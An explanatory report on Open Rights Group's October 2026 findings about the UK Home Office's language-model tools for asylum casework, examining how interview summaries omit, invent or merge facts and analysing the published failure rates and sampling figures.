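# Errors in the Home Office's Use of ChatGPT Models in Asylum Decisions: The Open Rights Group Findings of October 2026

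## How an asylum claim is decided and where the two AI tools are used

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (ORG), examines two AI tools that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses in asylum casework. One tool summarises the applicant's interview, and the other searches and summarises information about the applicant's country. ORG found that the interview summaries failed the department's checks more often after the rollout than in the pilot, and that nobody was checking the text the country tool produced. It called on the Home Office to suspend both tools.

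A person who wants to stay in the UK as a refugee must apply for asylum. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, the applicant needs a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country for a reason such as race, religion, nationality, political opinion or sexual orientation. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that ORG commissioned from three barristers, explains that the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 divides this test in two. The caseworker, the Home Office official who decides the claim (official papers also say "decision-maker"), first asks whether the applicant more likely than not has a characteristic that could attract persecution and does in fact fear it. If so, the caseworker applies a lower standard and asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would face persecution on return and find no protection.

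The answers depend on the applicant's account and on conditions in the country, and the Immigration Rules require the caseworker to consider all the material facts about both. In *Karanakaran*, a Court of Appeal case from 2000 that the barristers quote, Lord Justice Sedley held that asylum decision-makers must "take everything material into account". This duty makes it awkward to give a caseworker a summary, because an AI tool selects what to include before the caseworker starts weighing the evidence.

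### From registration to appeal

The claim starts with registration. The applicant gives biometric information, and an official holds a screening interview and asks for documents. Neither tool has a documented use at this stage.

Next comes the substantive interview, the main interview, in which the applicant has to explain in detail why they fear return. Beforehand, an official can use Asylum Policy Search (APS), the country information tool, to read up on the country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024, put the time saved at this point at about 12 minutes a case. Although this use comes before any decision, officials would naturally read about the country to prepare questions, and an interviewer who has read a poor account of it may never ask about facts that matter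 to the claim.

The interview takes place in private, in person or by video, in the applicant's first language or another that they understand. The Home Office advises applicants to keep the whole day free for it. Staff usually record the audio and transcribe it afterwards. The Home Office is also gradually introducing automated transcription, called "digital interviewing capability", but Open Rights Group's legal opinion could not establish what part AI plays in it. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The applicant or their lawyer can obtain both the transcript and the recording.

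Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the finished interview transcript into a short summary for the caseworker. The Home Office says the aim is to reduce "cognitive load" and speed up the caseworker's "(re)familiarisation" with the case. The official who decides a claim is not necessarily the one who held the interview. A caseworker who held it may remember the case well enough to notice a wrong detail in the summary, but for one who did not, the summary may be the first account of the claim they read.

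The caseworker then researches the country and writes the decision. The standard source is the country policy and information note (CPIN), a Home Office document on conditions in a country and how to treat common types of claim from it. Caseworkers can use APS again at this stage, where the pilot's figures show it saved about 25 minutes per case, twice the saving before the interview. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament in a written answer on 24 March that the department was also working on a letter-writing assistant for caseworkers (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

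The Home Office gives its decision in writing. It can grant refugee status, humanitarian protection or limited permission to stay, or it can refuse the claim. A refused applicant can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case, and there is a further right of appeal after that. The government has proposed reforming the appeal stage by creating an independent appeals body. This is the ordinary route for adults. Children's claims follow their own rules, and there is a streamlined process for manifestly well-founded claims, including those from people of certain nationalities.

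### What goes into each tool and what comes out

ACS runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a given text. The model receives the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for writing the summary. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, where the designers would specify which facts a summary must contain, how long it may be, and what to do when an applicant's answers conflict. The model then produces a short summary in its own wording. In the pilot, the summaries did not include references to pages of the transcript. The Home Office says the designers deliberately left these out to keep the tool technically simple, and that they could revisit this choice.

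APS works like a chatbot. The caseworker enters a query, and the tool finds relevant country documents and summarises them. The Home Office has not published examples, but the barristers suppose that a caseworker might ask whether gay men risk violence in a given country in a given year. According to the pilot evaluation, the tool draws on CPINs and on Country of Origin Information Requests, another set of Home Office country documents, but Norris mentioned only CPINs in a written answer of 13 April 2026. Unlike ACS in its pilot form, APS gives references, and users in the pilot reported that it supplied enough information and references for 82% of their queries. The Home Office says that a caseworker cannot decide a claim from the APS answer alone and needs to open the full document.

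Most of ORG's case rests on the fact that both tools write new text. A search engine for transcripts would take a caseworker to page 31 and show the applicant's words as recorded there. It might miss the right page, but it could not alter the text. A language model writes its own sentences, so its summary can merge two answers, soften one or drop a qualification, and a caseworker could not tell from the summary alone. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament by a campaigner at ORG and a co-author at SOAS University of London, also warns that the tools can filter or omit facts relevant to a decision.

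A Home Office spokesperson told *WIRED* that caseworkers use the tools "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). "Navigating" fairly describes part of what APS does, since it finds documents and refers to them. But it is a poor description of ACS as the department piloted it, because the summaries had no page references to help caseworkers find passages in the transcript. The summaries gave them something to read instead of the transcript, or at least before it.

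### Why the report speaks of ChatGPT

Open Rights Group describes both tools as built on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used in ChatGPT, its public chatbot. Caseworkers are not pasting transcripts into ChatGPT itself. The Home Office accesses the model through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service that organisations use to build their own software around such models.

Earlier accounts name an older model. *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, a Computing article about documents that the campaign group Foxglove obtained under freedom of information law, says ACS uses "a GPT-4-based model". ORG wrote GPT-4 in *Automating the Hostile Environment* in January 2026, but had changed this to GPT-4o by June. In late October, GPT-4 appeared again in *WIRED*, based on documents from ORG. Loose naming could explain the differences, since GPT-4o belongs to the GPT-4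 family. The Home Office may also have changed models, since the first ACS pilot began in the month GPT-4o came out. The department could settle the question, but as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, it has only referred publicly to "a Large Language Model", and no published government document names the one it uses.

Two models given the same transcript and the same prompt will write different summaries, so an error rate measured on one is weak evidence about the other. The Home Office has said that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction". Open Rights Group objected in January that nobody outside had verified this, and that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the models on its platform, so the tool's behaviour could change without the department's knowledge. The objection is sound, but it does not contradict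 the Home Office, because a tool that learns nothing from its users can still behave differently after its model is replaced. An OpenAI spokesperson told *WIRED*, according to Bot Mutiny, that the company will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If either tool depends on GPT-4, the Home Office will have to move to another model, and the existing test results will no longer describe the system in use.

### The rollout

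The department built these tools to get through a backlog. At the end of September 2025, after a 36% fall in a year, 62,171 cases covering 80,841 people were still waiting for an initial decision. The department rolled out APS to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025.

ACS took longer to roll out. The Home Office had planned to introduce it in January 2026, but ORG says it reached all caseworkers in April. In ministerial answers, Norris wrote on 13 April that ACS was due that month, and on 20 April that it "has not yet been rolled out operationally". If ORG's date is right, the tool went live in roughly the last ten days of April. The live record that ORG examined, which runs to July, therefore covers little more than three months of general use.

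ORG also states that the Home Office uses the tools "in every asylum decision", but the published evidence shows only that every caseworker has access to them. Illingworth notes that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS has produced. The share of decisions that involve the tools may well be high, but nobody outside the department can say what it is, so any estimate of how many applicants a faulty summary could have affected is also uncertain.

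### How ORG gathered its evidence

ORG's report resulted from a six-month investigation. Its web page is dated 12 October 2026, though some accounts give the 13th. Two MPs did much of the questioning: Bell Ribeiro-Addy of Labour, the governing party, and Carla Denyer of the Greens. Between March and August 2026 they tabled eleven written questions, which a minister has to answer on the parliamentary record. They also wrote to the minister and received two replies, from Norris on 22 June and from his successor, Anna Turley, on 7 August.

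The remaining source is a set of freedom of information (FOI) requests. Anyone can use these to ask a public body for information it holds, though the body may refuse on set grounds. Open Rights Group (ORG) counts six FOI responses among its sources. Illingworth counts ten requests, five of which the Home Office refused because answering would cost too much, and *WIRED* also gives ten. The figures may not conflict, because one counts requests and the other counts responses, which could include refusals. According to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which covers the full 20-page report, ORG complained that the department had withheld key information on staff training, the prompts and how it tests the tools, and had at times contradicted itself in its replies.

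ORG runs a campaign called "Ban AI in immigration decisions", and its campaigner Sara Alsherif was already demanding "an immediate ban on the use of these tools" when the legal opinion appeared in March 2026, as ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, reported. ORG had therefore largely made up its mind before the investigation began. This does little to undermine the figures, because they came from Home Office ministers and officials, who knew their answers would become public and had no motive to make the tools look worse than they are. ORG's wording is less reliable. Its list of findings says there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries, but also reports that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of them. That may be far too few, but the results of those checks are the main evidence of how the tool performs in live use.

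## What kinds of error appear in the interview summaries

The Home Office has published neither a list nor an example of the mistakes ACS has made. In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed about one in eleven because, according to the Home Office evaluation, these were "inaccurate or had missing information". A summary that gave a wrong year would have counted the same in that figure as one that left out an episode of torture.

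The barristers who advised Open Rights Group pointed out in March 2026 that nobody outside the Home Office could tell how many of these summaries contained invented material and how many had ordinary summarising mistakes. People outside the department also don't know whose summaries went wrong. Open Rights Group had noted in January that the errors might be spread evenly or concentrated in certain nationalities, languages or complicated cases. When an MP asked about error rates in April, Norris described how the department had run the pilots.

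Someone also made an FOI request for information about the pilot evaluation, which the Home Office refused. On 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, sided with the department. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), rests on two legal exemptions, one for the formulation of government policy and one for information provided in confidence. Open Rights Group's six months of questions did not turn up an example of a faulty summary either. Its published findings quote none, and EIN mentions none in its account of the full report.

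Some press reports have made the evidence sound more specific than it is. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that less than half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them "the correct information". The evaluation found that 42% thought it gave them the right *amount* of information. That was 11 of only 26 respondents, and the others may have wanted more or less detail. In Byline Times' *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, Foxglove then cited Context for the claim that half of the caseworkers said the tool gave them incorrect information, which the survey did not find.

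### How specialists mark a summary

Since the rollout, Home Office subject matter experts (SMEs) have scored a small sample of the summaries on a marking form. The department has not published the form, and ORG found it unclear what counted as a "fail", according to EIN. A September FOI response, which Illingworth quotes, shows that the form has five criteria, including usefulness, factual consistency and relevance. For relevance, the SME scores whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview.

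A summary fails only if the SMEs judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth points out that the SMEs score relevance but cannot fail a summary for it, so a summary could get the lowest possible mark for leaving out important facts and still pass.

The usefulness test will catch some omissions. If an applicant fears persecution for being gay and the summary never mentions it, a specialist is unlikely to call the summary a useful guide to the case. But a summary can correctly explain what a claim is about, contain no false statements, and still omit the one fact the claim depends on. A caseworker would probably find that summary helpful and would have no reason to distrust it.

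Some false statements could pass too. A consistency score of 3 is enough, and an SME who gives a 3 instead of the top mark has presumably noticed something wrong. The Home Office has not disclosed how the form defines each score, so it is unclear how wrong a summary can be and still get a 3.

The rule is reasonable if caseworkers use the summary as the department describes, to get their bearings before reading the whole transcript, because they will then come across the omitted fact. The rule is much harder to defend if caseworkers read the transcript less closely because they have the summary. Illingworth notes that the time ACS saved in the pilot was time spent reviewing transcripts, which suggests that at least some caseworkers read them less closely.

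In the 2024 pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information alone. The SMEs' current checks are less strict about omissions, so some summaries that would have failed in 2024 could pass today. The failure rates from the two periods therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

### One interview and three faulty summaries

Since no real example is public, an invented one has to serve. Suppose that an applicant, speaking through an interpreter, makes these statements at three points in a long interview:

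> *Page 12:* The police came to my shop in March 2021. They asked about my brother, because he was organising for the opposition. They kept me for two days and let me go. Nobody hit me that time.
>
> *Page 31:* The other time was after the election, maybe June 2022, I am not sure. These were men in ordinary clothes. My neighbour said they were security service. They kept me for nine days and burned my arm with cigarettes.
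>
> *Page 38:* I forgot to say, before the second time I had started giving out leaflets for my brother.

#### A summary that leaves something out

> Police detained the applicant for two days in March 2021 and asked about his brother, an opposition organiser. Around June 2022, men in plain clothes detained him for nine days and burned his arm. A neighbour said they were from the security service.

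Everything in this summary is accurate, but it omits the leaflets, which were the only political act the applicant carried out himself. A caseworker who relied on it would think the authorities had been interested in him only because of his brother. This summary would almost certainly pass under the SMEs' rule.

Any summary of a 50-page transcript has to leave out nearly everything. A language model writes a summary that is likely given its instructions and the texts it learned from, normally without listing all the facts and checking them against the legal test. In most writing about a man's detention and torture, a remark about leaflets would be a minor detail, but it matters here because a refugee claim depends on why someone was persecuted. Unless the prompt makes the model look for such facts, it may treat the remark as minor, as it would in a news story.

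The barristers also cite research showing that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and lose information from the middle. An asylum interview may well open with routine questions about identity and close with formalities, which would leave most of the applicant's story in the middle.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for language models on Korean court work, includes a similar omission in a legal summary. The Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and had sent the case back after rejecting the lower court's reasoning. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out both the evidence for the finding on capacity and the Supreme Court's response to the lower court. This suggests that a second model checking a summary would not always notice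 an omission. The example doesn't show how often models make such omissions when writing summaries, because Qwen3.5-9B was only judging this one.

Omissions may also be harder to get rid of than false statements. Illingworth had recently tested four chatbots on health questions and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. He tested different systems on a different task, so the result may not carry over to ACS. If the same were true of asylum summaries, the fail rule would be strictest about the problem that better models are already reducing.

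#### A summary that adds something

> Police detained the applicant for two days in March 2021. Around June 2022, men in plain clothes detained him for nine days and burned his arm with cigarettes. A local hospital treated the burns after his release.

The applicant never mentioned a hospital, so the summary's reference to one is a fabrication (often called a hallucination), an error in which a model states something its source does not contain. This error could harm his claim, even though it seems to support it, because the caseworker may wonder why he has not produced any hospital records.

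This happens because the model writes in small pieces,
at each step calculating which pieces are likely to come next given the prompt, the transcript and what it has written so far. The transcript strongly influences these probabilities, but so does everything the model learned in training. Many accounts of burns go on to mention treatment, so when the transcript doesn't cover what happened after a burn, the model can add treatment to the summary, and the addition will fit naturally with the true sentences around it.

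*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, describes a real case in which a model generated a witness statement from an interview. The statement included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described the woman. Witness statements often contain descriptions like this, which would explain why the model produced one.

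Extractive tools, which copy sentences from a source, have fewer opportunities to fabricate information. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the research, explains that summaries in new wording are more prone to fabrication because paraphrasing can create false information. ACS has a higher risk of this error because it does not copy sentences.

A fabrication can also reverse a text's meaning while using the vocabulary a reader would expect. In the same Korean case, the model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court, when it had rejected that court's reasoning. The summary also reduced capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. *TriBench-Ko* points out that each false element was close to ideas that do come up in disputes about capacity. An asylum summary could go wrong in the same way, with an invented threat or warrant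 that resembles those in thousands of other claims.

An SME who compared the hospital summary with the transcript should notice the extra sentence. The summary might still pass, because the rest of it is correct and one false sentence might lower the consistency score only to 3.

#### A summary that merges and alters events

> In June 2022 the police detained the applicant for nine days, questioned him about his brother's politics and burned his arm with cigarettes.

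This sentence contains several errors. It joins two detentions into one and moves the questions about the brother from the first to the second. It calls the men in ordinary clothes the police and omits the neighbour's part in identifying them. The applicant said "maybe June 2022, I am not sure", but the summary gives the month as a fact. If he later names a different month, he will seem to have changed his story.

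These passages are easy to merge. Both describe men who came for the applicant, kept him for some days and let him go, and they are 19 pages apart. A model that has to fit both into a short text may attach a detail from one to the other, since little more than the phrase "the other time" distinguishes them. Shortening also tends to remove doubt, because phrases such as "maybe" and "my neighbour said" take up space and seem to add little. But they show how the applicant knows something and how sure he is of it.

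*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in dialogue summaries, names several of these faults, including attributing a statement to the wrong speaker, distorting a speaker's viewpoint and putting the turns of a conversation in the wrong order. The wrong-speaker error matters particularly in asylum interviews because officials often put suggestions to the applicant. If an official asks "So the police did this?" and the applicant gives a vague reply, a summary could present the official's guess as the applicant's evidence.

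The study also tested whether language models could find such errors when given a few worked examples. GPT-5 was good at finding missed turns and distorted viewpoints, and moderately good at finding wrong speakers and material from outside the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on wrong speakers, outside material and turns in the wrong order, but moderately or badly on the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, was weaker overall. These results support using a second model to check summaries, and newer models may well do better. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed somewhat in which errors they caught best, so the Home Office would need to test any checker on asylum transcripts before relying on it.

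### Why asylum interviews are hard to summarise

Besides being long, many transcripts contain an interpreter's English rather than the applicant's own words. If the interpreter uses one English word for two different kinds of official, no summariser can recover the distinction. The policing paper also warns that a translation tool may replace or soften offensive language in a victim's statement, and a human interpreter might do the same. In an asylum claim, an insult can be important evidence because what the attackers called their victim may show why they attacked.

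People also seldom describe frightening events in the order they happened. They go back to correct themselves, or mention something important only when a later question reminds them. The barristers add that applicants convey much through implication and emotion, and they cite research in which language models had trouble with subtext in short stories. An applicant who says "they did to me what they do to women there" has disclosed something serious without naming it. A model may omit the remark because it is vague, or replace it with a specific act that the applicant never described.

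The barristers also cite research showing that language models are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. The summaries could therefore get names, family terms and the ranks of local officials wrong more often for some nationalities than for others. The pilot could not show whether this happens, because the groups were too small for the Home Office to test every characteristic of the applicants.

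Some mistakes will already be in the transcript before ACS receives it, so even a summary that is faithful to the transcript could misreport what the applicant said. The barristers note that automated transcription can be less accurate for certain racial groups. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* adds that using a language model to tidy up an automatic transcript can create more errors if the model wasn't trained for that task.

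*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared language models' summaries of human transcripts with their summaries of speech recognition transcripts, using recorded conversations in African-accented English, including medical ones. Another language model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated closely with those of human experts (0.816). Summaries of the machine transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average, which the study attributed to transcription errors that could make the models lose critical medical information. A second measure, which compares the general meaning of two texts, showed no significant difference, so a summary can evidently resemble a good one in overall meaning and still lack important details.

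In the same study, experts who did not know who had written each summary generally preferred the leading models' summaries to physicians' reference summaries. They found that the models kept more key facts from conversations of ten minutes or more. The human-written summaries ranked among the top three only for recalling the diagnosis. The study suggested that physicians were short of time and might prefer to be brief.

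Asylum caseworkers are short of time too, and may not remember every fact in a 50-page transcript. A fair test of ACS would compare its omissions with those of caseworkers who work from the transcript alone, but the Home Office has not published such a comparison. The medical results do not show which would omit more, because an asylum interview can take most of a day and a crucial fact may come up only once.

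### The withheld prompt and the missing references

How often these errors occur will depend partly on the prompt. The prompt might tell the model to keep words that express doubt, list each detention separately or write "not stated" where the applicant gave no answer. Instructions can also cause errors. If the prompt asks for events in date order, for example, the model has to give each event a place in the sequence even when the applicant was unsure of the date.

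The Home Office withheld the prompt, citing cyber security and possible abuse of the system. The barristers found this hard to understand and argued that outsiders could offer useful criticism if they could read it. The department may fear that someone who knew the instructions could coach applicants to phrase their answers so that the model would pick them up. That is conceivable, but the department could still publish a list of the facts that every summary has to include, which would at least show whether the designers thought of the leaflets.

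Illingworth tried to get around the refusal by reconstructing the prompt himself. He took the applicant's place in the interview and set out to generate the summary a hundred times to see how it changed. The test is sensible because official guidance for civil servants, which the barristers quote, warns that generative tools can give different answers to the same question. An SME's approval of one summary therefore doesn't show that the model would produce an equally good one from the same transcript next time. But Illingworth used a reconstructed prompt and only one interview, so his test can't show how often the real tool fails or which errors it makes.

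Some caseworkers told the pilot's evaluators that they had saved little time because the summaries lacked page references. With references, a caseworker could have caught two of the three faults in the invented example. No page of the transcript supports the sentence about the hospital, and a caseworker who checked the merged detention against page 31 would have read that the men wore ordinary clothes.

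The barristers suggested that the department could build an index instead, listing, for example, the paragraphs where the applicant describes torture. This would take caseworkers to the applicant's own words, but neither references nor an index would reveal the leaflets if the model had missed page 38. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* notes that finding omissions in a generated statement depends partly on what the people in the interview remember. A caseworker who did not conduct the interview would have to read the transcript to learn about the leaflets.

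## How often the interview summaries failed

The Home Office has released two figures for faulty ACS summaries. Specialists rejected 9% of summaries in the 2024 pilot, and specialists failed 22% of a small sample at a first check after the 2026 rollout. Open Rights Group concluded that error rates had gone up. The raw numbers support this, but they come from different kinds of check, and the department has published incomplete information about both.

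### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office ran the ACS pilot in two Decision Making Units, the teams of caseworkers who decide claims, and chose them because they were available. For eight weeks in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool while 15 others worked without it as a comparison group. In a second eight-week phase in September and October, 45 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. Over the two phases, the users logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

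The department used the comparison group to measure speed and decision quality. On average, ACS users took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, and a check of sample decisions found similar quality in both groups. These results don't measure how often the summaries were wrong, since the comparison group had none.

Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9%, so that error rate is a complete count for the pilot. Caseworkers then handled those cases in the ordinary way. The evaluation doesn't say how many summaries the specialists checked. They removed about 30 if the 334 logged cases include the rejected ones, or about 33 out of 367 if they don't. The 334 cases come to only about three per user in each eight-week phase, so users may have left some unlogged, and the true total may have been larger.

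A complete count of a small pilot is still weak evidence about how the tool would perform elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 334 runs from about 6% to 13%, which is roughly the range of underlying error rates that could plausibly have produced this result, given chance variation in which cases came up. The interval doesn't account for the choice of the two units, which, according to the evaluation, were not meant to represent the rest. Norris told Parliament that the Cabinet Office Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods, which counts in the pilot's favour but doesn't make the two units more typical.

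#### The 23% who were "not fully confident"

When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave the 9% figure and said that 23% of users in the pilot were "not fully confident" in the summaries. Open Rights Group reports the second figure as 23% of caseworkers.

The 23% figure almost certainly represents six of the 26 users who replied to the survey after the first phase, out of 60 who were sent it. The other percentages from the ACS survey also fit whole numbers of people out of 26. Only six of 45 users replied after the second phase, and the evaluators discarded their answers. The 95% interval for six out of 26 runs from about 11% to 42%, and even that range assumes that the 34 users who didn't reply to the first survey would have answered much like those who did.

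The six caseworkers in the survey had doubts about summaries that remained after specialists had removed the ones they thought were faulty. Their doubts don't give an error rate, because a caseworker can doubt an accurate summary or miss an error, particularly an omission.

### The checks after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, the department's subject matter experts checked 203 live summaries. Illingworth, citing an FOI response, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. The failures were 22% of the 203 checked.

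Those results add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries without a known outcome. If the SMEs never finished marking them, the failure rate should be 45 out of 184, or 24%. If all 19 had something wrong with them, it would be 64 out of 203, or 32%. The SMEs may have flagged these summaries as doubtful without failing them, since Illingworth explains that a summary that fails "or is flagged" goes to a second review. But then 64 summaries should have gone to that review, and only 56 did. The other eight might still have been waiting when the department answered the request.

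According to EIN, ORG concluded that the specialists had found 22% of the sampled summaries "not fit for use" at the first review and 15% at the second. The second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, but the 15% is a share of the original 203. The two percentages can't be added together, because most of the 30 had presumably already been counted among the 45 that failed the first review.

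If all 45 failed summaries went to the second review, along with 11 that an SME had only flagged, the second reviewers upheld between 42% and 67% of the original failures. They passed 26 of the 56 summaries. If all 26 had originally failed, 19 summaries failed twice, and if the 26 included all 11 flagged summaries, 30 did. That is a lot of disagreement between people who were presumably applying the same form to the same texts.

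Which percentage to prefer depends on the purpose of the second review, which the department has not explained. If a more senior specialist settles doubtful cases, 15% is the department's considered verdict, and the 22% includes summaries that the first SME marked too harshly. If someone instead corrects the tool's instructions, generates the summary again and marks the new version, 22% describes what caseworkers received, and the 30 are cases that the correction didn't fix. Some of the 56 may also have come from outside the sample, for instance because a caseworker had complained about them. In that case the 15% is a ratio between two different groups of summaries and means very little.

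The 15% is probably somewhat low, even on the reading that favours the department. The second review can overturn a mistaken fail, but there is no sign that anyone rechecks summaries that passed without a flag. If second reviewers had checked the 139 passes and failed just 5% of them, seven more summaries would have failed, bringing the rate to 18%.

### Has the failure rate risen?

The 95% interval for 45 failures out of 203 is about 17% to 28%, entirely above the pilot's interval of 6% to 13%. If the pilot's sample size was roughly 334, a gap this large would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand times. The failure rate rose by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 20.

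The 15% is much closer to the pilot's rate. Its interval runs from about 11% to 20% and overlaps with the pilot's. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear about once in 25 times. Many researchers would call that narrowly significant because the usual threshold is one in 20, but a slightly more cautious version of the same test gives a result that misses the threshold. ORG called both percentages "significantly higher" than 9%. In the statistical sense, this is clearly true of the 22% but doubtful for the 15%.

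These calculations account only for chance. They assume that the pilot's specialists and the current SMEs were looking for the same faults in the same kind of summary, but there are several reasons to think they weren't.

SMEs can no longer fail a summary for missing information alone, which by itself suggests that the 22% understates the increase. But the usefulness test could have the opposite effect, since an accurate summary that is too vague to help anyone might have passed in 2024 and would fail now. The markers may also have been different. The evaluation calls them "technical specialists", and if they knew more about software than about asylum law, they could have missed omissions that an experienced asylum official would spot immediately.

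Nobody outside the department knows how the SMEs picked the 203 summaries. A random sample of everything ACS produced would give a fair estimate of the failure rate. If the SMEs looked for long transcripts or unusual claims to find the tool's weak points, their failure rate would be higher than the one caseworkers see. If they took whichever summaries were easiest to get, the estimate could be too high or too low. They may also have checked most of the summaries in the first few weeks and then had the prompt changed, in which case the 22% would describe an early version of the tool.

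The claims have also changed. According to the May 2026 edition of the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*, 98% of Syrian claims succeeded at initial decision in the year to March 2025 and 9% in the year after. The department stopped deciding Syrian claims when the Assad regime fell in December 2024 and resumed in July 2025. Interviews with Syrians in 2026 probably cover rather different subjects from those in 2024, and may well be harder to summarise, because applicants now have to show why they are still in danger. Similar shifts for other nationalities could change the error rate even if the tool had stayed the same.

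ACS may therefore perform no worse than it did in 2024. But the figures show no sign of improvement, even though the Home Office's own evaluation recommended dealing with the tool's known limitations before a full rollout. The department had a year between publishing that advice and putting the tool into general use. Successful fixes should have brought the failure rate well below 9%, but the lower end of the interval for even the more favourable figure is 11%.

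In the pilot, a summary that the specialists rejected never reached a caseworker. Since the rollout, the specialists have checked only a sample. If that sample is representative, the summaries caseworkers use have been faulty at about the rates the specialists found.

### Did specialists check only 0.3% of the summaries?

Open Rights Group reports that SMEs checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July. It divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, which is four months at an average of 17,515 a month. But EIN's account of the full report makes clear that the 17,515 are cases, not summaries, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. Illingworth does the same calculation but is more careful, adding that the department "could replace it with a real figure tomorrow".

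ORG's figure of 17,515 is also hard to reconcile with official statistics. The August edition of the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) counts 115,872 people who received an initial decision in the year to June 2026, or about 9,700 a month. That count includes partners and children on the same application. Applications are the better unit because ACS summarises interviews. *Asylum statistics* (Kirk-Wade, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, gives 69,800 applications covering 85,900 people for the same year, or 1.23 people per application. If decisions had the same ratio, the department decided about 7,800 cases a month, less than half of ORG's figure. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), from late November, gives a similar figure of 96,000 claims decided "in the last year", or 8,000 a month, but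 does not specify whether these are people or applications.

The size of the queue rules out the possibility that the department was unusually busy in the spring. According to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*, 35,744 cases were awaiting an initial decision at the end of March 2026. Its August 2026 edition puts the number at the end of June at 32,401, a fall of 3,343. Between 2 March and 30 June, 22,234 people made new claims. Even if each of them had a separate case and all of them applied after the end of March, only about 25,600 cases could have left the queue in those three months through a decision, a withdrawal or anything else. At 17,515 a month, more than 52,000 would have left.

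So the 17,515 must be a count of something other than cases decided. It might include appeals, or it might include each case twice, once at the interview and again at the decision, which would give roughly this total.

Decisions fell sharply that spring. The total for the year to March 2026 was 128,300 people, and the total for the year to June was 12,428 lower, so the department must have decided the claims of about 12,400 fewer people in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025. EIN reports that ORG also found a fall, with monthly decisions since April about 42% below those of a year earlier. If the 42% applies to these three months, decisions fell from about 29,600 people to 17,200. At 1.23 people per application, that is about 13,900 cases, or 4,600 a month. This is only a rough estimate, because ORG may have counted applications instead of people and its period may run beyond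 June. The fall also does not show that ACS slowed anyone down, because the queue was by then less than half as long as a year before.

The four-month period is also too long, because Norris was still calling ACS "not yet fully operational" on 28 April, which leaves about three months. The table shows how much these choices affect the result.

| Assumption | Cases | 203 as a share |
|---|---|---|
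| Open Rights Group's 17,515 a month, for four months | 70,060 | 0.3% |
| Average rate of decisions in the year to June 2026, for four months | about 31,400 | 0.6% |
| The same rate, for three months | about 23,500 | 0.9% |
| Estimated rate after the 42% fall, for three months | about 13,900 | 1.5% |

Each row assumes that ACS produced one summary for every case. If caseworkers often didn't use ACS, the SMEs checked a larger share of the summaries. The rows also use the number of decisions to estimate the number of interviews. This leaves out some interviews that the tool will have summarised in cases that were still undecided in July or ended in a withdrawal, and including them would make the share smaller. On balance, a share near 1% seems more likely than 0.3%.

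Under the same assumptions, with one summary per case, a 15% failure rate across 13,900 cases would mean about 2,000 faulty summaries in three months, while 22% across 23,500 cases would mean about 5,200. Both estimates depend on the SMEs' sample being typical.

### How much a sample of 203 can show

How accurately a sample measures the failure rate depends on the number of summaries checked and whether the SMEs chose them at random. The share checked, which ORG criticises for being only 0.3%, has almost no effect on accuracy. Opinion polls, for example, use one or two thousand people to represent tens of millions.

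The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, which measures how far a random sample tends to stray from the truth, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the proportion that failed and *n* is the number checked. For the first review this is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 / 203, or about 0.029. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.7 percentage points either way. (The intervals above come from a slightly refined version of the formula, which works better for small samples.)

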